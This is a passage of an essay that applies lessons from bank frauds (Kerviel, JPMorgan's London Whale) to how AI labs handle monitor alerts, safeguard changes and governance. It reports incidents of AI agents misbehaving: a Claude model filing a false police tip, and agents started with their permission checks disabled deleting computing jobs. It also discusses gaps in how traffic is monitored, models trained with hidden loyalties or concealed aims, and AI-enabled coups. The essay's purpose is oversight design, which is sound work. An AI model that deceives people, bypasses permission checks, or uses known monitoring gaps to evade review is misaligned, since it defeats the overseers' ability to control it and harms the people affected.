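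Eurex, an outside exchange, had independent records of Kerviel's trades, the kind of evidence the bank's own controls lacked, and had sent the bank letters asking about them. The bank only put the questions in those letters to Kerviel. It could instead have asked Eurex for his total position and compared that with its own figures.

Fimat, the group's brokerage, also began an investigation in November, after one of its desks earned unusually large revenues from business that included Kerviel's. Its investigators suggested examining the increase together with Société Générale. Fimat's management thought this was premature, and the investigation was unfinished when the bank discovered the fraud.

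### Eight trades in January 2008

At the end of 2007, Kerviel had eight fictitious forwards (agreements to trade later at a price fixed now) on the bank's books, which helped hide his profits for the year. The other party was supposedly ClickOptions, which belonged to the bank's group, so the trades did not appear in the daily report on counterparty risk (the risk that the other party will fail to pay).

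On 2 January 2008, Kerviel asked to change the counterparty on the trades, and the next day they listed Baader, a small outside broker. He supplied a document setting out their terms. A middle office employee noticed that the document reversed the direction of the trades and emailed to sort out the problem.

The change brought the trades into the daily risk report, though faulty data transfers delayed this until Monday 7 January. The report then showed a risk of €2.3 billion on Baader, which was so large that the risk staff suspected an error.

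On Tuesday they passed the alert to a front office support team, and an employee there asked Kerviel about it. He replied that "this materializes the give up of puts made late", and promised to rebook the trades. The employee later admitted not understanding the explanation. The same morning, a routine copy of the bank's trade data went to the accountants who calculated its capital requirements.

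On Wednesday, a colleague in the support team twice asked Kerviel to correct the problem. That evening he said he had cancelled the trades. He also asked his trading assistant to enter a provision the next morning, which would replace the trades as a way to hide the profits.

By Thursday 10 January the trades had disappeared from the risk report. The support team told the risk department that Kerviel had corrected them, without explaining what had been wrong, and the risk department closed the case.

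The accountants reopened it on 15 January. Their copy of the data predated the cancellation, so it still contained the eight trades, which added about €3 billion to the total used to calculate the bank's capital requirement. An accountant asked the support team about the trades and learned that Kerviel had cancelled them. Most earlier alerts would have ended there, but the accountant asked Kerviel how he had rebooked the trades. When his answer did not address the question, the accountant took the matter to a manager.

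Kerviel also claimed that another accounting team had approved his treatment of the trades, but that team could find no record of it. On 16 January, the middle office reassured the accountants that it had received confirmations from Baader, but Kerviel had forged them. Another accountant phoned him several times that day and still could not follow his explanations. That evening, a colleague called an urgent meeting.

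By the meeting on 17 January, Kerviel had learned that the figure was so high because Baader had no collateral agreement with Société Générale. He now said that the real counterparty was a different bank, which reduced the figure to about €390 million. The accountants asked him for a signed contract or another document that the legal department had validated.

On Friday they warned the front office. One of its staff was surprised by the size of the trades and the involvement of a broker, and went to question Kerviel in person. Kerviel forwarded another forged email, supposedly from the second bank. At a meeting that evening, somebody suggested calling the second bank the next day. On Saturday 19 January, Société Générale learned that the trades did not exist.

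This was 11 days after Kerviel's first explanation, and he had spent most of them building his last position, which reached €49 billion. Staff could have made the call earlier without new powers or technology. The discovery was also partly luck, because if Kerviel had named the second bank at the start, the trades would have added about an eighth as much to the capital calculation, and the accountants might never have asked about them.

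### Fifty transcripts a week

AI labs have many more alerts to deal with. They let AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, do much of their work. Other models, called monitors, read transcripts of what the agents did and flag anything that looks harmful. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI testing organization Apollo Research, collects what labs have published about the people who read these flags.

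On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week, so people read at most one in a million.

OpenAI's published figures imply that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its internal coding agents' transcripts went on to further review. That looks much higher than Anthropic's rate, but a person may not read every transcript escalated for review. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes close monitoring of internally deployed models, along with sandboxes (sealed environments) and safeguards that block actions. Pistillo and colleagues note that OpenAI claims to monitor most, rather than all, of the settings in which it uses its models.

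All these systems watch agents, not people. They could still produce evidence about an employee, for example one who told an agent to alter a safeguard. Suppose that ten of the 100,000 flags in a week concerned one employee's conduct, and that Anthropic chose its 50 transcripts at random. Each flag would have a one in 2,000 chance of reaching a human reader. The chance that anybody would read at least one of the ten is

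1 − (1 − 1/2,000)¹⁰ ≈ 0.5%

For a 50% chance, people would have to read about 6,700 transcripts a week. At 15 minutes each, that would take more than 40 full-time reviewers.

Anthropic uses automated filters to discard what look like false positives, and AI summaries to help people decide what to read. This can make people much more likely to see serious flags than if they chose at random. Suppose 20 of the 100,000 flags are serious. With random selection, a person would read one of them about every two years. If a filter placed 16 of the 20 among the final 50, people could read those 16 within the week.

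But this works only if a single transcript shows how serious the problem is. If an employee's ten flags each look minor, a filter that ranks flags one by one may discard all ten every week, and the chance that anyone reads them falls from 0.5% to almost zero. Société Générale's staff likewise judged anomalies one at a time. The filter may also make the same mistakes as the monitor, particularly if they are similar models, and nobody reads a flag that the filter wrongly discards.

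A lab can check the filter by having people read a few randomly chosen discarded flags. If 1% of the discarded flags were serious, reviewers who read five a week, or 260 a year, would have a 93% chance of finding at least one within a year. This would be a crude test, since 1% of 100,000 flags is a thousand serious cases a week, but it would reveal a filter that was failing badly.

According to Pistillo and colleagues, no lab has published a test of how well its human reviewers perform. Anthropic acknowledged it had not extensively evaluated the summaries or the human review, and OpenAI listed reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

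### How long an alert waits

Anthropic reports that its reviews almost always happen within a week. OpenAI can be much faster. In one incident that Pistillo and colleagues describe, its monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the agent's run two and a half hours after that, so most of the delay came after the review had started.

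A sudden rise in flags would make the wait longer. At 50 transcripts a week, a backlog of 5,000 would take 100 weeks to clear. A lab would presumably assign more people, but they would have to learn the work while the backlog grew.

In the most urgent cases, a lab can stop the activity first and investigate afterwards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, describes a classifier that detects when a model is trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. If the review is then slow, the lab loses some work, but the model does not get more time to act.

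Reviewers can't follow up on an alert that never appears. In July 2026, a Claude model that Anthropic was using internally or testing sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called unacceptable (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, 2026).

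An earlier incident, in April 2026, went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The office of US Representative Casar argued in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

The amount of traffic that a lab monitors may explain some of these delays. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, lists the share of traffic that each monitor covers. The shares range from all of the reasoning by agents on common platforms to 0.02% of the traffic that fits no other category. The hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models all occurred in traffic that it sampled at 0.2%, so a given transcript had a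 one in 500 chance of being monitored.

### What labs know about their own staff

Labs have published far less about how they monitor employees. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report has sections on security monitoring and on monitoring proposed code changes, and both kinds of monitoring could detect misconduct by a person as well as a model. The company also plans to have AI search its development records for misconduct by either. No major lab appears to have published how many alerts about its staff it receives, how many a person reads, or what evidence it needs to close one.

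An accident at Anthropic revealed a gap in its monitoring. According to ai.rud.is, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The company did not log this employee's use of AI or cover it with automated monitoring. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many computing jobs.

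Anthropic found out because other people's jobs were gone. A quiet change to a safeguard would leave no such obvious sign. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it can't confirm this because there is no record. It has since added controls that would probably have prevented the agents from skipping the permission checks, but its monitoring still does not cover every employee or all use of its sensitive clusters.

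Even complete monitoring of agents would miss a change that an engineer made by hand, so alerts about people have to come mainly from the comparisons in the previous section, such as checking the approved prompt against the one in use. These comparisons should produce far fewer alerts than agent monitoring does. If the hypothetical 50-person lab makes 60 changes to its safeguards in a week, and one in 20 doesn't match an approval, its staff will have three alerts, few enough to investigate properly.

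### When to close an alert

An alert about a safeguard should stay open until someone has evidence that did not come from the person being questioned. A document forwarded by that person doesn't count. Kerviel forged seven emails, and Société Générale's inspectors later identified them partly by searching the bank's email archive, which had no trace of the originals. A checker should get the document from its supposed author, using contact details that the person being questioned didn't supply.

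Many of Kerviel's trades named no counterparty, so there was nobody to call. A missing name is itself a reason to keep the alert open. The checker should also be able to explain in writing what happened and how the evidence supports that account. The support employee who did not understand Kerviel on 8 January could not have written that explanation.

For the invented lab, the rule might work like this.

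| Alert | Possible explanation | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier was less strict for 40 minutes overnight | An emergency, now over | The customer's original complaint, and a list of the requests that got through |
| A customer without approval skipped the classifier | The paperwork is late | Confirmation from the customer and from the person who agreed to the exemption |
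| A new test result has replaced a worse one | The first test had a bug | A repeat of both tests by someone outside the team |
| An hour of logs is missing | Routine maintenance | The maintenance team's own schedule, and records from other machines |

A lab should not close an alert just because the anomaly has vanished. The risk department at Société Générale closed its case when the eight trades disappeared, but the accountants could still see them in a copy made the day before Kerviel cancelled them. A lab should save the relevant settings and logs automatically whenever an alert appears. If an engineer then restores a classifier's threshold, somebody still has to find out why the threshold changed and what the model answered in the meantime.

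An absence of alerts can also be misleading. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran all traffic from its human feedback vendors, which supply people to rate and test models, without the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests. According to ai.rud.is, this involved roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the record of what they would have flagged, so no suspicious request reached a reviewer. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse. A lab could catch such a failure much sooner by investigating any unexpected fall in alerts.

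Larger discrepancies should go to more senior people. A bank can set the threshold in money. If Société Générale had required its accountants to report any internal gap above €100 million to senior management, they would have reported Kerviel in May 2007, about eight months before the bank found him. An AI lab has no single measure of size, but it can use rough categories. The reviewer might be allowed to close an alert about a change that reached no users. A senior person in another department might have to close an alert about a model in public use, and a board committee might have to close one about the weights or the most dangerous subjects.

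Managers ignored the anomalies in April and May 2007, which shows that escalation also needs a deadline. The lab could send each large alert to two people in different reporting lines and require a written decision within, say, two working days. If neither replied, the alert would go to the next level up. The safeguard would stay at its last approved setting until someone settled the alert.

For changes that affect training, a lab could go further and pause training until any serious alert is resolved. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before a lab continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, and its guidelines cover investigations of misalignment incidents. An unexplained change to safety-training data would leave an obvious gap in that documentation, whether a model or a person made it.

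Finally, someone should be able to see all the alerts about one person together, including those that colleagues have closed. If an employee makes six emergency changes in a month, each may have a good explanation, but the pattern needs explaining too. The same view should include alerts about the agents an employee runs. Otherwise, alerts about 20 agents working for one employee will look like 20 unrelated cases.

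The number of alerts about a person is a poor measure of how suspicious they are. In a lab with 5,000 staff, 100,000 flags a week would average 20 per person, and staff whose job is to attack models would have far more. Reviewers should compare people who do similar work, and look for repeated explanations, growing amounts and alerts that disappear soon after someone asks about them, all of which appeared in Kerviel's record.

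### False alarms and privacy

Most people such a system flags will be innocent. After the fraud, the inspectors searched Société Générale's trading activities worldwide for anyone who had used Kerviel's techniques or whose record had similar warning signs. They examined 315 people, including 179 of the 1,365 employees in his division. None had used his methods to commit fraud.

The proportions would be similar at a lab. Suppose two of its 2,000 employees are quietly weakening safeguards, and grouping alerts by person flags both of them and 2% of everyone else. The lab then has 42 people to look into, 40 of whom have done nothing wrong. If it treats all 42 as suspects, it will drive away good staff and make the rest reluctant to use emergency powers when they should.

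Another reason to check records before questioning people is that investigators can call a counterparty or repeat a test without accusing anyone. If the evidence supports an employee's explanation, they can close the alert quickly and record why. That record may protect the employee if someone raises the matter again, and it is more useful to an honest engineer than a manager's vague memory of having trusted them.

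Labs don't need to read everyone's private messages either. All 39 alerts directly linked to Kerviel's fraud came from checks on trades, risks, accounts and fees, and the bank could have caught him by following up almost any of them. It didn't need the trading assistant's email with his hidden profit in the subject line, though that would have been strong evidence. A lab can similarly limit routine monitoring to actions that affect safeguards, weights, evaluations and logs. It can require a specific open alert and two people's approval before anyone searches an employee's messages.

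Reviewers can also work without names at first. The system could show them that employee 317 has had six emergencies, and reveal the name only when the evidence meets a set standard. In a team of six safeguards engineers, colleagues would probably guess who it was, so the reviewers should come from outside the team. The lab should tell staff what it records and how long it keeps the data. This gives a dishonest employee some idea of what to avoid, but an insider would know much of it anyway. The comparisons work even when people know about them, as long as nobody can alter both records.

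## Bind the people who set and interpret the limits

Escalating an alert helps only if the senior person who receives it has to act on it. Unlike Jérôme Kerviel, senior people can stop an alert without anyone breaking a rule, by raising the limit or changing how the organization measures compliance with it. JPMorgan's losses in 2012 are the best-documented example. The fullest account is *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

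### JPMorgan

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested about $350 billion of deposits that the bank had not lent out. One of its portfolios, managed in London, held credit derivatives, whose value depends on the perceived risk that companies will default. The portfolio grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion in March 2012. Bruno Iksil placed many of the trades, and rival traders nicknamed him the London Whale.

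Value at risk (VaR) estimates how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. JPMorgan used a 95% level, so a VaR of $100 million meant the model predicted a larger loss on about one day in 20.

In mid-January 2012, the CIO's trades pushed the whole bank's VaR above its limit of $125 million for four days. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, approved a temporary limit of $140 million. In late January, the CIO began using a new model, and its own VaR fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million, although it hadn't sold anything. This took the CIO from 39% over its $95 million limit to 31% under it.

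The bank's own Management Task Force later found serious flaws in the model. It ran on spreadsheets, and staff copied data between them by hand. One formula was supposed to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the formula gave 10/210, or 4.8%, instead of 10/105, or 9.5%. The error probably halved the volatility that the model measured.

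The model's designer worked for the CIO and had never built a VaR model before. A separate JPMorgan group reviewed the model and approved it, but the Task Force thought the group may have overlooked some flaws because the CIO was pressing for a quick decision. This doesn't prove bad faith, and the CIO had argued that the old model overstated its risk. But people look less hard for mistakes that make their own figures better.

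The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the CIO's limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012. By mid-April, one measure of how much the portfolio would lose if credit markets worsened was more than 1,000% over its limit. CIO staff argued that the measure was out of date and needed replacing. Another measure had indicated in late February that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year. A CIO risk manager dismissed the results as "garbage", but the portfolio eventually lost $6.2 billion.

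The traders also had some choice about how to report their losses. Dealers quote a range of prices for a credit derivative, and the CIO had normally used the midpoint as its mark, the value a bank gives a position at the end of the day. From late January, it increasingly chose marks within the range that made its losses look smaller. On a $157 billion portfolio, a difference of 0.1% is worth $157 million. By mid-March, a trader's spreadsheet showed that the marks made the losses look $432 million smaller than the midpoints would have.

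The staff who reviewed the marks mainly checked whether each fell within an acceptable range, and most did. Better evidence was available from JPMorgan's investment bank, which valued similar derivatives at the midpoint, and from the CIO's trading partners, which disputed its valuations by as much as $690 million. In July, JPMorgan restated its first-quarter results, adding $660 million to the portfolio's losses.

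Leeson and Kerviel invented trades and deceived their superiors, but the CIO's trades were real. Senior managers and the bank's regulator received notices when the CIO exceeded the VaR limit, and the bank formally approved the new model. Only the marks resembled a lone trader's concealment. US prosecutors charged two traders over them in 2013 but dropped the case in 2017. The Task Force did find a gap in the bank's approval of the model. The CIO calculated VaR with in-house software that the model reviewers had never approved. The reviewers had thought the CIO was using an approved product from an outside vendor. Comparing the approved model with the one in use, as the previous sections recommend for AI safeguards, could have exposed this difference, but it would not have shown whether the old limit still made sense under the new model.

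JPMorgan published its two reviews in January 2013. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, called the exercise an inside job and noted that the Task Force described its views on Dimon as consistent with the conclusions "he himself has reached". The Task Force did say Dimon could have better tested what he was told. According to JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), a board committee also reviewed the losses with its own lawyers and expert adviser, and agreed with the substance of the Task Force's report. The board halved Dimon's pay for the year to $11.5 million. But Dimon chaired that board, and the Senate subcommittee's report two months later was much harsher about senior management.

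### Management override

International Standard on Auditing 240 warns that managers are in a unique position to commit fraud because they can manipulate records by overriding controls that "otherwise appear to be operating effectively". Auditors must treat the risk of such overrides as significant in every organization, however honest its managers seem.

The standard is about fraud in financial statements, so it doesn't cover an executive who openly raises a limit and has the authority to do so. But the weakness it describes is more general. Subordinates who run a control depend on their manager for pay, duties and promotion. A second signature adds little if both signatories are following the same executive's instruction. Subordinates may also rely on that executive to tell them whether an exception is legitimate, and they may not recognize an abuse because authorizing exceptions is much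 of a manager's job.

The standard therefore gives three tasks to auditors, who do not report to the managers they check. The auditors test unusual entries in the accounts, particularly late ones. They look for a business reason behind unusual transactions, and they examine management's estimates for bias, partly by comparing last year's estimates with what happened.

The test for bias is the most useful one for AI labs. An honest company will sometimes estimate its bad debts too high and sometimes too low. If its errors keep raising reported profits, the auditor has a reason to look further, even if each estimate was defensible. A lab makes similar estimates when it judges that a model is just below a capability threshold or that a safeguard is good enough. An outside reviewer could list every close call from the past two years, record which way each one went, and compare it with what the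 lab learned after release. If honest close calls were equally likely to go either way, the chance of eight in a row favouring release would be 0.5⁸, or 0.4%. The odds are rarely that even, so a run of eight wouldn't be enough to accuse the lab of bias, but it would justify an investigation.

### Who can change a lab's limits

All twelve safety frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 covered accountability and how the company would update the framework. Nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. The table shows who held the main powers at four of the companies under the frameworks then in force.

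| Lab | Who approves a deployment | Who approves a change to the framework | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The board |
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The same, on the same advice | The board, which has a safety committee |
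| Google DeepMind | An internal governance body, which judges the safety case | Not clearly stated | Google's management and Alphabet's board |
| Microsoft | Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | The company, after review by its Chief Responsible AI Officer | Senior management and the board |

None of these companies needed an outsider's approval to release a model. Boards could intervene, but in most cases only if somebody told them of a reason to. Anthropic had the strictest rule on amendments, which management could propose but not approve. At OpenAI, the person who decided whether a model met the framework could also approve changes to the framework.

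OpenAI's framework also allowed the company to relax its own requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and conclude that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI's leaders would judge whether the company had met them.

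The frameworks do not last long. Anthropic replaced its framework two months after METR's comparison, and OpenAI was preparing a new one by August 2026.

Pistillo and colleagues found in November 2026 that responsible scaling officers, chief scientists, chief executives and safety committees still held the power to approve or stop a release. They think labs have delegated decision-making to AI agents less than any other part of AI research, though they expect this to change. But AI agents already summarize and filter evaluation results, so an executive with the formal power to approve a release may see only the results an agent selected.

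### Limits expressed in words

JPMorgan's limit was a number, so its managers had to change the risk model or the number to escape it. Many AI limits are written in words that staff can simply reinterpret. Anthropic's 2025 policy applied one set of protections to a model that could "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make certain weapons, and a higher set to one that could "substantially uplift" a state programme. OpenAI's "High" level for biology depended on whether a model could give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance". Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds because it valued their flexibility while the science of measuring risk was immature.

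Microsoft has a point, because a test score can be precise but a poor guide to whether a model would help someone make a weapon. xAI and Magic rely more heavily on benchmarks, according to METR, but a numerical limit is only as good as the test behind it, as JPMorgan discovered. Still, somebody has to decide what "meaningful" means, and if those people also want to release the model, they can relax the limit without changing the framework's text.

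One way to limit this freedom is to fix what a model is compared with. OpenAI measured assistance against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind used a baseline without generative AI. Suppose a lab instead compared each model with its predecessor and treated a 20% increase in dangerous assistance as insignificant. If each of five releases added 20%, the total increase would be 1.2⁵ − 1, or about 149%, and the lab would never have recorded a significant change.

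A lab can also write down how it will interpret results before it has them. It could write a few hypothetical sets of results, some just above the threshold and some just below, explain how it would classify each, and publish them or deposit them with an outside body. If the lab later classified real results differently from a similar hypothetical case, it would have to explain what made them different.

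Anthropic may face a test of this kind, because Pistillo and colleagues report that the company expects it may soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Reasonable people could disagree for months about when progress became dramatic.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 change

In May 2025, Anthropic changed a safety standard shortly before having to meet it. The standard, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), was the set of protections Anthropic's policy required for models that might significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A new version of the policy took effect on 14 May. On 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and announced that it had activated ASL-3 for that model.

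The new version narrowed the group of insiders that ASL-3 security had to stop by excluding "sophisticated insiders", a category that covered employees with access to systems that process model weights. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, criticized Anthropic for quietly weakening the requirement at the last minute so that the company could meet it. Anthropic had called the change minor, but Greenblatt replied that outsiders could not tell whether it was, because the company had not disclosed how many employees had such access or explained which systems counted.

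A reasonable argument for the exclusion is that it is much harder to stop theft by people who work with the weights every day than by anyone else. A lab that promised to stop them and couldn't would have a standard it didn't meet. If Anthropic had realized that its original wording required more than any lab could deliver, correcting it was more honest than claiming to comply.

But because of the timing, outsiders can't know whether Anthropic corrected an error or avoided an inconvenience. The criticism would have been much weaker if Anthropic had made the same change six months earlier and estimated how many people the change affected. The change also concerned the people this kind of control is meant to restrain. Nine months later, as Delaney and colleagues noted, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report still placed sophisticated insiders outside the standard. By then the company was at least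 stating the gap openly.

Anthropic's current policy recommends restricting even the chief executive, which goes well beyond the original ASL-3 standard. But the recommendation is meant for a time when AI can automate most AI research, so it doesn't fill the gap before then.

### Revising a limit without escaping it

Leaders need to be able to change limits. Labs set most of their thresholds before anyone had seen a model close to them, and some were bound to be wrong. A threshold may measure something harmless or miss a danger that nobody foresaw. A lab that could not revise its framework would waste effort on the wrong protections, and its staff would come to treat the whole framework as a formality. Leaders also need to be able to make changes quickly. Pistillo and colleagues cite estimates that AI capabilities are doubling about every four months, so a rule can be out of date within a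 year.

The simplest restriction is a notice period. If Anthropic had required 90 days' notice before weakening a standard, its change of 14 May would have taken effect on 12 August. Anthropic would have had to meet the original standard for Claude Opus 4, delay the model, or announce that it was releasing the model in breach of its policy. The public would have learned more from any of these than it did from the amendment.

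Notice periods have drawbacks. A lab with a pointless restriction would have to keep it for three months, and a competitor might gain an advantage. So stricter rules should take effect at once, and the lab could handle an urgent need to loosen a rule with an exception that expires, like the emergency access described earlier. A lab could also fix the rules for a model when its main training run begins, and apply later amendments to that model only if they were stricter. This would remove the temptation to rewrite a rule because a particular model had failed it.

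Publishing a reason is less of a burden than a delay, and California already requires large developers to do it when they materially change their frameworks. But the law allows 30 days after the change, and a published reason may not be informative. In January 2012, JPMorgan could have published a sincere explanation of its new VaR model, saying that the old one overstated the risk. A useful reason is one that events can prove wrong. The lab could state what it expects to happen under the new limit, such as no increase in successful attempts to get dangerous biology advice, and the date it will check.

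Running the old and new measures side by side would have worked best at JPMorgan. When the bank abandoned the new model in May 2012, it restated the CIO's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. Managers who saw both measures every day would have known that the apparent drop in risk came from the new model.

A changed measure also needs a changed limit. On the day of the switch, the new model gave half the old figure for the same positions. To allow the same amount of risk as before, the limit should have fallen too:

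$95 million × (66/132) = $47.5 million

JPMorgan kept its limit at $95 million when it changed risk models, which allowed positions that the old model would have put at roughly $190 million. If the managers believed the old limit was too strict, they could have argued separately for a higher one. A lab that replaces a dangerous-capability test must also choose whether to adjust its threshold. If a model scored 26% on the old test and 13% on the new one, it would be over a 20% threshold on the old test but under it on the new one.

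If every new model scores 99% on the old test, running it alongside a harder test won't help the lab set a threshold for the harder one. The lab can instead run the harder test on older models whose abilities it already understands, and set the threshold from their results.

Having someone without a stake in the release approve it would address the motive directly, but such people are hard to find. AI lab staff, including safety staff, often own shares in the company, and outside evaluators may want to be invited back. JPMorgan's board instead gave its risk staff some protection. According to JPMorgan Chase, the board's risk committee would have to agree to hiring or firing the chief risk officer, and management would consult the committee on that officer's pay. A lab could do the same for whoever judges its models against the framework. That person would still have a stake in the company,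 but the chief executive alone could not dismiss them for an unwelcome answer.

Running both measures and fixing the rules at the start of training seem the most valuable of these restrictions, because neither depends on finding someone impartial. I know of no study that compares them at AI labs, and no major lab appears to have adopted both.

### Boards and trusts

In most companies, the board has to enforce restrictions on leaders. It can dismiss the chief executive, which no safety team can do. But it meets only occasionally and gets most of its information from the people it oversees. The CIO's managers did not bring their problems to JPMorgan's board in time. The board later asked for systematic reports on model approvals, important limits and responses to breaches, and told internal audit to examine the risk function more regularly. An AI lab's board could likewise ask for reports on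 every threshold that management changed or reinterpreted, every exception it granted, and every time it rejected its safety staff's advice.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its strongest power and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. They had given little public explanation, which made it hard for anyone to support them. The episode showed that a board's legal power may have little effect if staff and investors side with the chief executive, though it doesn't settle whether the directors were right to dismiss him.

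Under the structure OpenAI adopted in 2025, a foundation controls the company, and the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's, which separates the committee from daily commercial decisions. But the foundation owned about a quarter of the company at the time of the change, so it has a large financial interest in the company's success.

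The members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust own no shares in the company. The Trust can elect a majority of Anthropic's board, and it can now call for outside review of the company's risk reports. It is one of the few bodies at any lab with real power and no direct financial stake. But a sufficiently large majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. This would protect the company if the Trust worked badly, as Anthropic intended, but the trustees would be least secure in a dispute that united the investors against them.

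At other companies, the board may already have little independence. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, and Alphabet's two founders together control a majority there. At the next shareholders' meeting, these founders could vote out a director who had blocked their plans.

Stix and colleagues propose a more specialized board to supervise how a lab uses its models internally, supported by a team that monitors use and enforces the lab's policies. Having its own staff would help with the board's shortage of information. The board would be much less useful if the chief executive chose its members and could dissolve it.

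### Hidden loyalties

The leaders discussed so far in this section wanted to release a model or avoid admitting a loss. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by the research organization Forethought, examines the worse possibility that a few people at the top of a lab or government might make AI systems secretly loyal to them and use those systems to take power.

They start from the observation that seizing power has always required many people's help. Soldiers can refuse to fire and officials can refuse to carry out orders, so even a ruthless leader needs enough of them to cooperate. If AI systems could do most of this work, a leader would need far fewer people. They then assume that a small group could control how a lab trains its most capable models, that the group could make a model serve it while appearing to serve everyone, and that governments and armed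 forces would come to depend on that lab's models. A model loyal to the group might pass that loyalty on to successors it helped train.

Several of these steps are open to doubt. Training a frontier model currently involves many people, some of whom would probably notice and object. Competing labs have models of similar strength, and a government that used models from several labs would be harder to capture. A hidden loyalty would have to survive further training and go unnoticed in millions of ordinary conversations, and discovery would ruin everyone involved. There is no public evidence that any lab's leaders have attempted this.

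The objection about staff is getting weaker. Pistillo and colleagues report that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work that month, up from under 1% in February. People still directed most of the work, but fewer of them may need to understand each part of it. Stix and colleagues warned in 2025 that power could build up undetected inside a company that automated its own research, and that this could eventually disrupt democratic institutions.

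The evidence on detection is mixed. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model with a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. All four knew that something was wrong, which a real auditor would not. More recently, Pistillo and colleagues reported that standard alignment tests failed to distinguish Anthropic's production models from one that researchers had intentionally trained to misbehave. An outside auditor who gets only the finished model is therefore poorly placed to rule out a hidden loyalty, and a leader who wanted to hide one would have reason to withhold everything else.

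Davidson and colleagues recommend that labs publish rules on how their models should respond to requests that would help someone seize power, audit models for hidden loyalties, and secure the training process against their own senior staff. They also want labs to share powerful capabilities with several institutions, so that no small group has sole use of them. Sharing means more people could misuse or steal the model, but limiting it to bodies that can check one another, such as a legislature, a court and an executive agency, would reduce that risk.

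Most of these safeguards would be worth having even if nobody ever attempted a coup, because a training process that a chief executive cannot secretly alter is also harder for a spy or a misaligned model to alter.

### A model that refuses its developer

AI systems that replace people who might have refused an order could be trained to refuse it themselves. Claude's Constitution tells the model not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. It compares the model to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. It asks the model to consider whether the power was gained by a fair process, whether courts or elections can still restrain it, and whether the action depends on secrecy.

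This check has an advantage over boards because the model receives the request directly and can refuse it without anyone reporting the matter to a committee.

But the people a model is meant to restrain can train it differently or use another model. The Constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company also has specialized models that do not fully fit it. A helpful-only model would not refuse at all. Even an ordinary model has to judge a request from the information it is given, which is often not enough to establish whether an unusual instruction comes from a legitimate government programme or from someone lying about one.

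Making refusal stronger is also risky, because a model that resisted its developer whenever it suspected an abuse of power might also resist when it was mistaken, or when the developer was correcting a fault in the model. Anthropic therefore lets Claude refuse to take part in such an abuse, but says it should not deceive or sabotage its overseers, or try to escape, even if it concludes that Anthropic's leaders are engaged in extreme misconduct. That seems the right balance while nobody can reliably verify a model's judgement, but it means the model can't stop leaders who find help elsewhere.

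A lab could make refusals more useful by automatically sending a record of some of them to people the chief executive does not control, either the board's safety committee or a trust. These would be cases where an internal model declined a request because it appeared to help someone seize power or secretly alter a safeguard. Most of the records would come from misunderstandings or deliberate tests. The same committee or trust should have to approve any change to the training that teaches the model to refuse such requests, and any new use of a version without that training.

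## Protect staff who report and give outsiders access

A board or trust can't act on a hidden change it doesn't know about, and colleagues often know before any auditor does. At UBS, the most senior trader on Kweku Adoboli's desk knew for almost eight months that the desk's results were false but told nobody in management.

### The colleague who knew

John Christopher Hughes worked in London with Adoboli and two junior traders and usually reported the desk's profit or loss at the end of each day. On 20 January 2011, Adoboli told him in a chat message about the "Umbrella", a fund of profits that Adoboli had not declared to the bank. Adoboli could release some of it on a bad day to make the desk's results look steadier.

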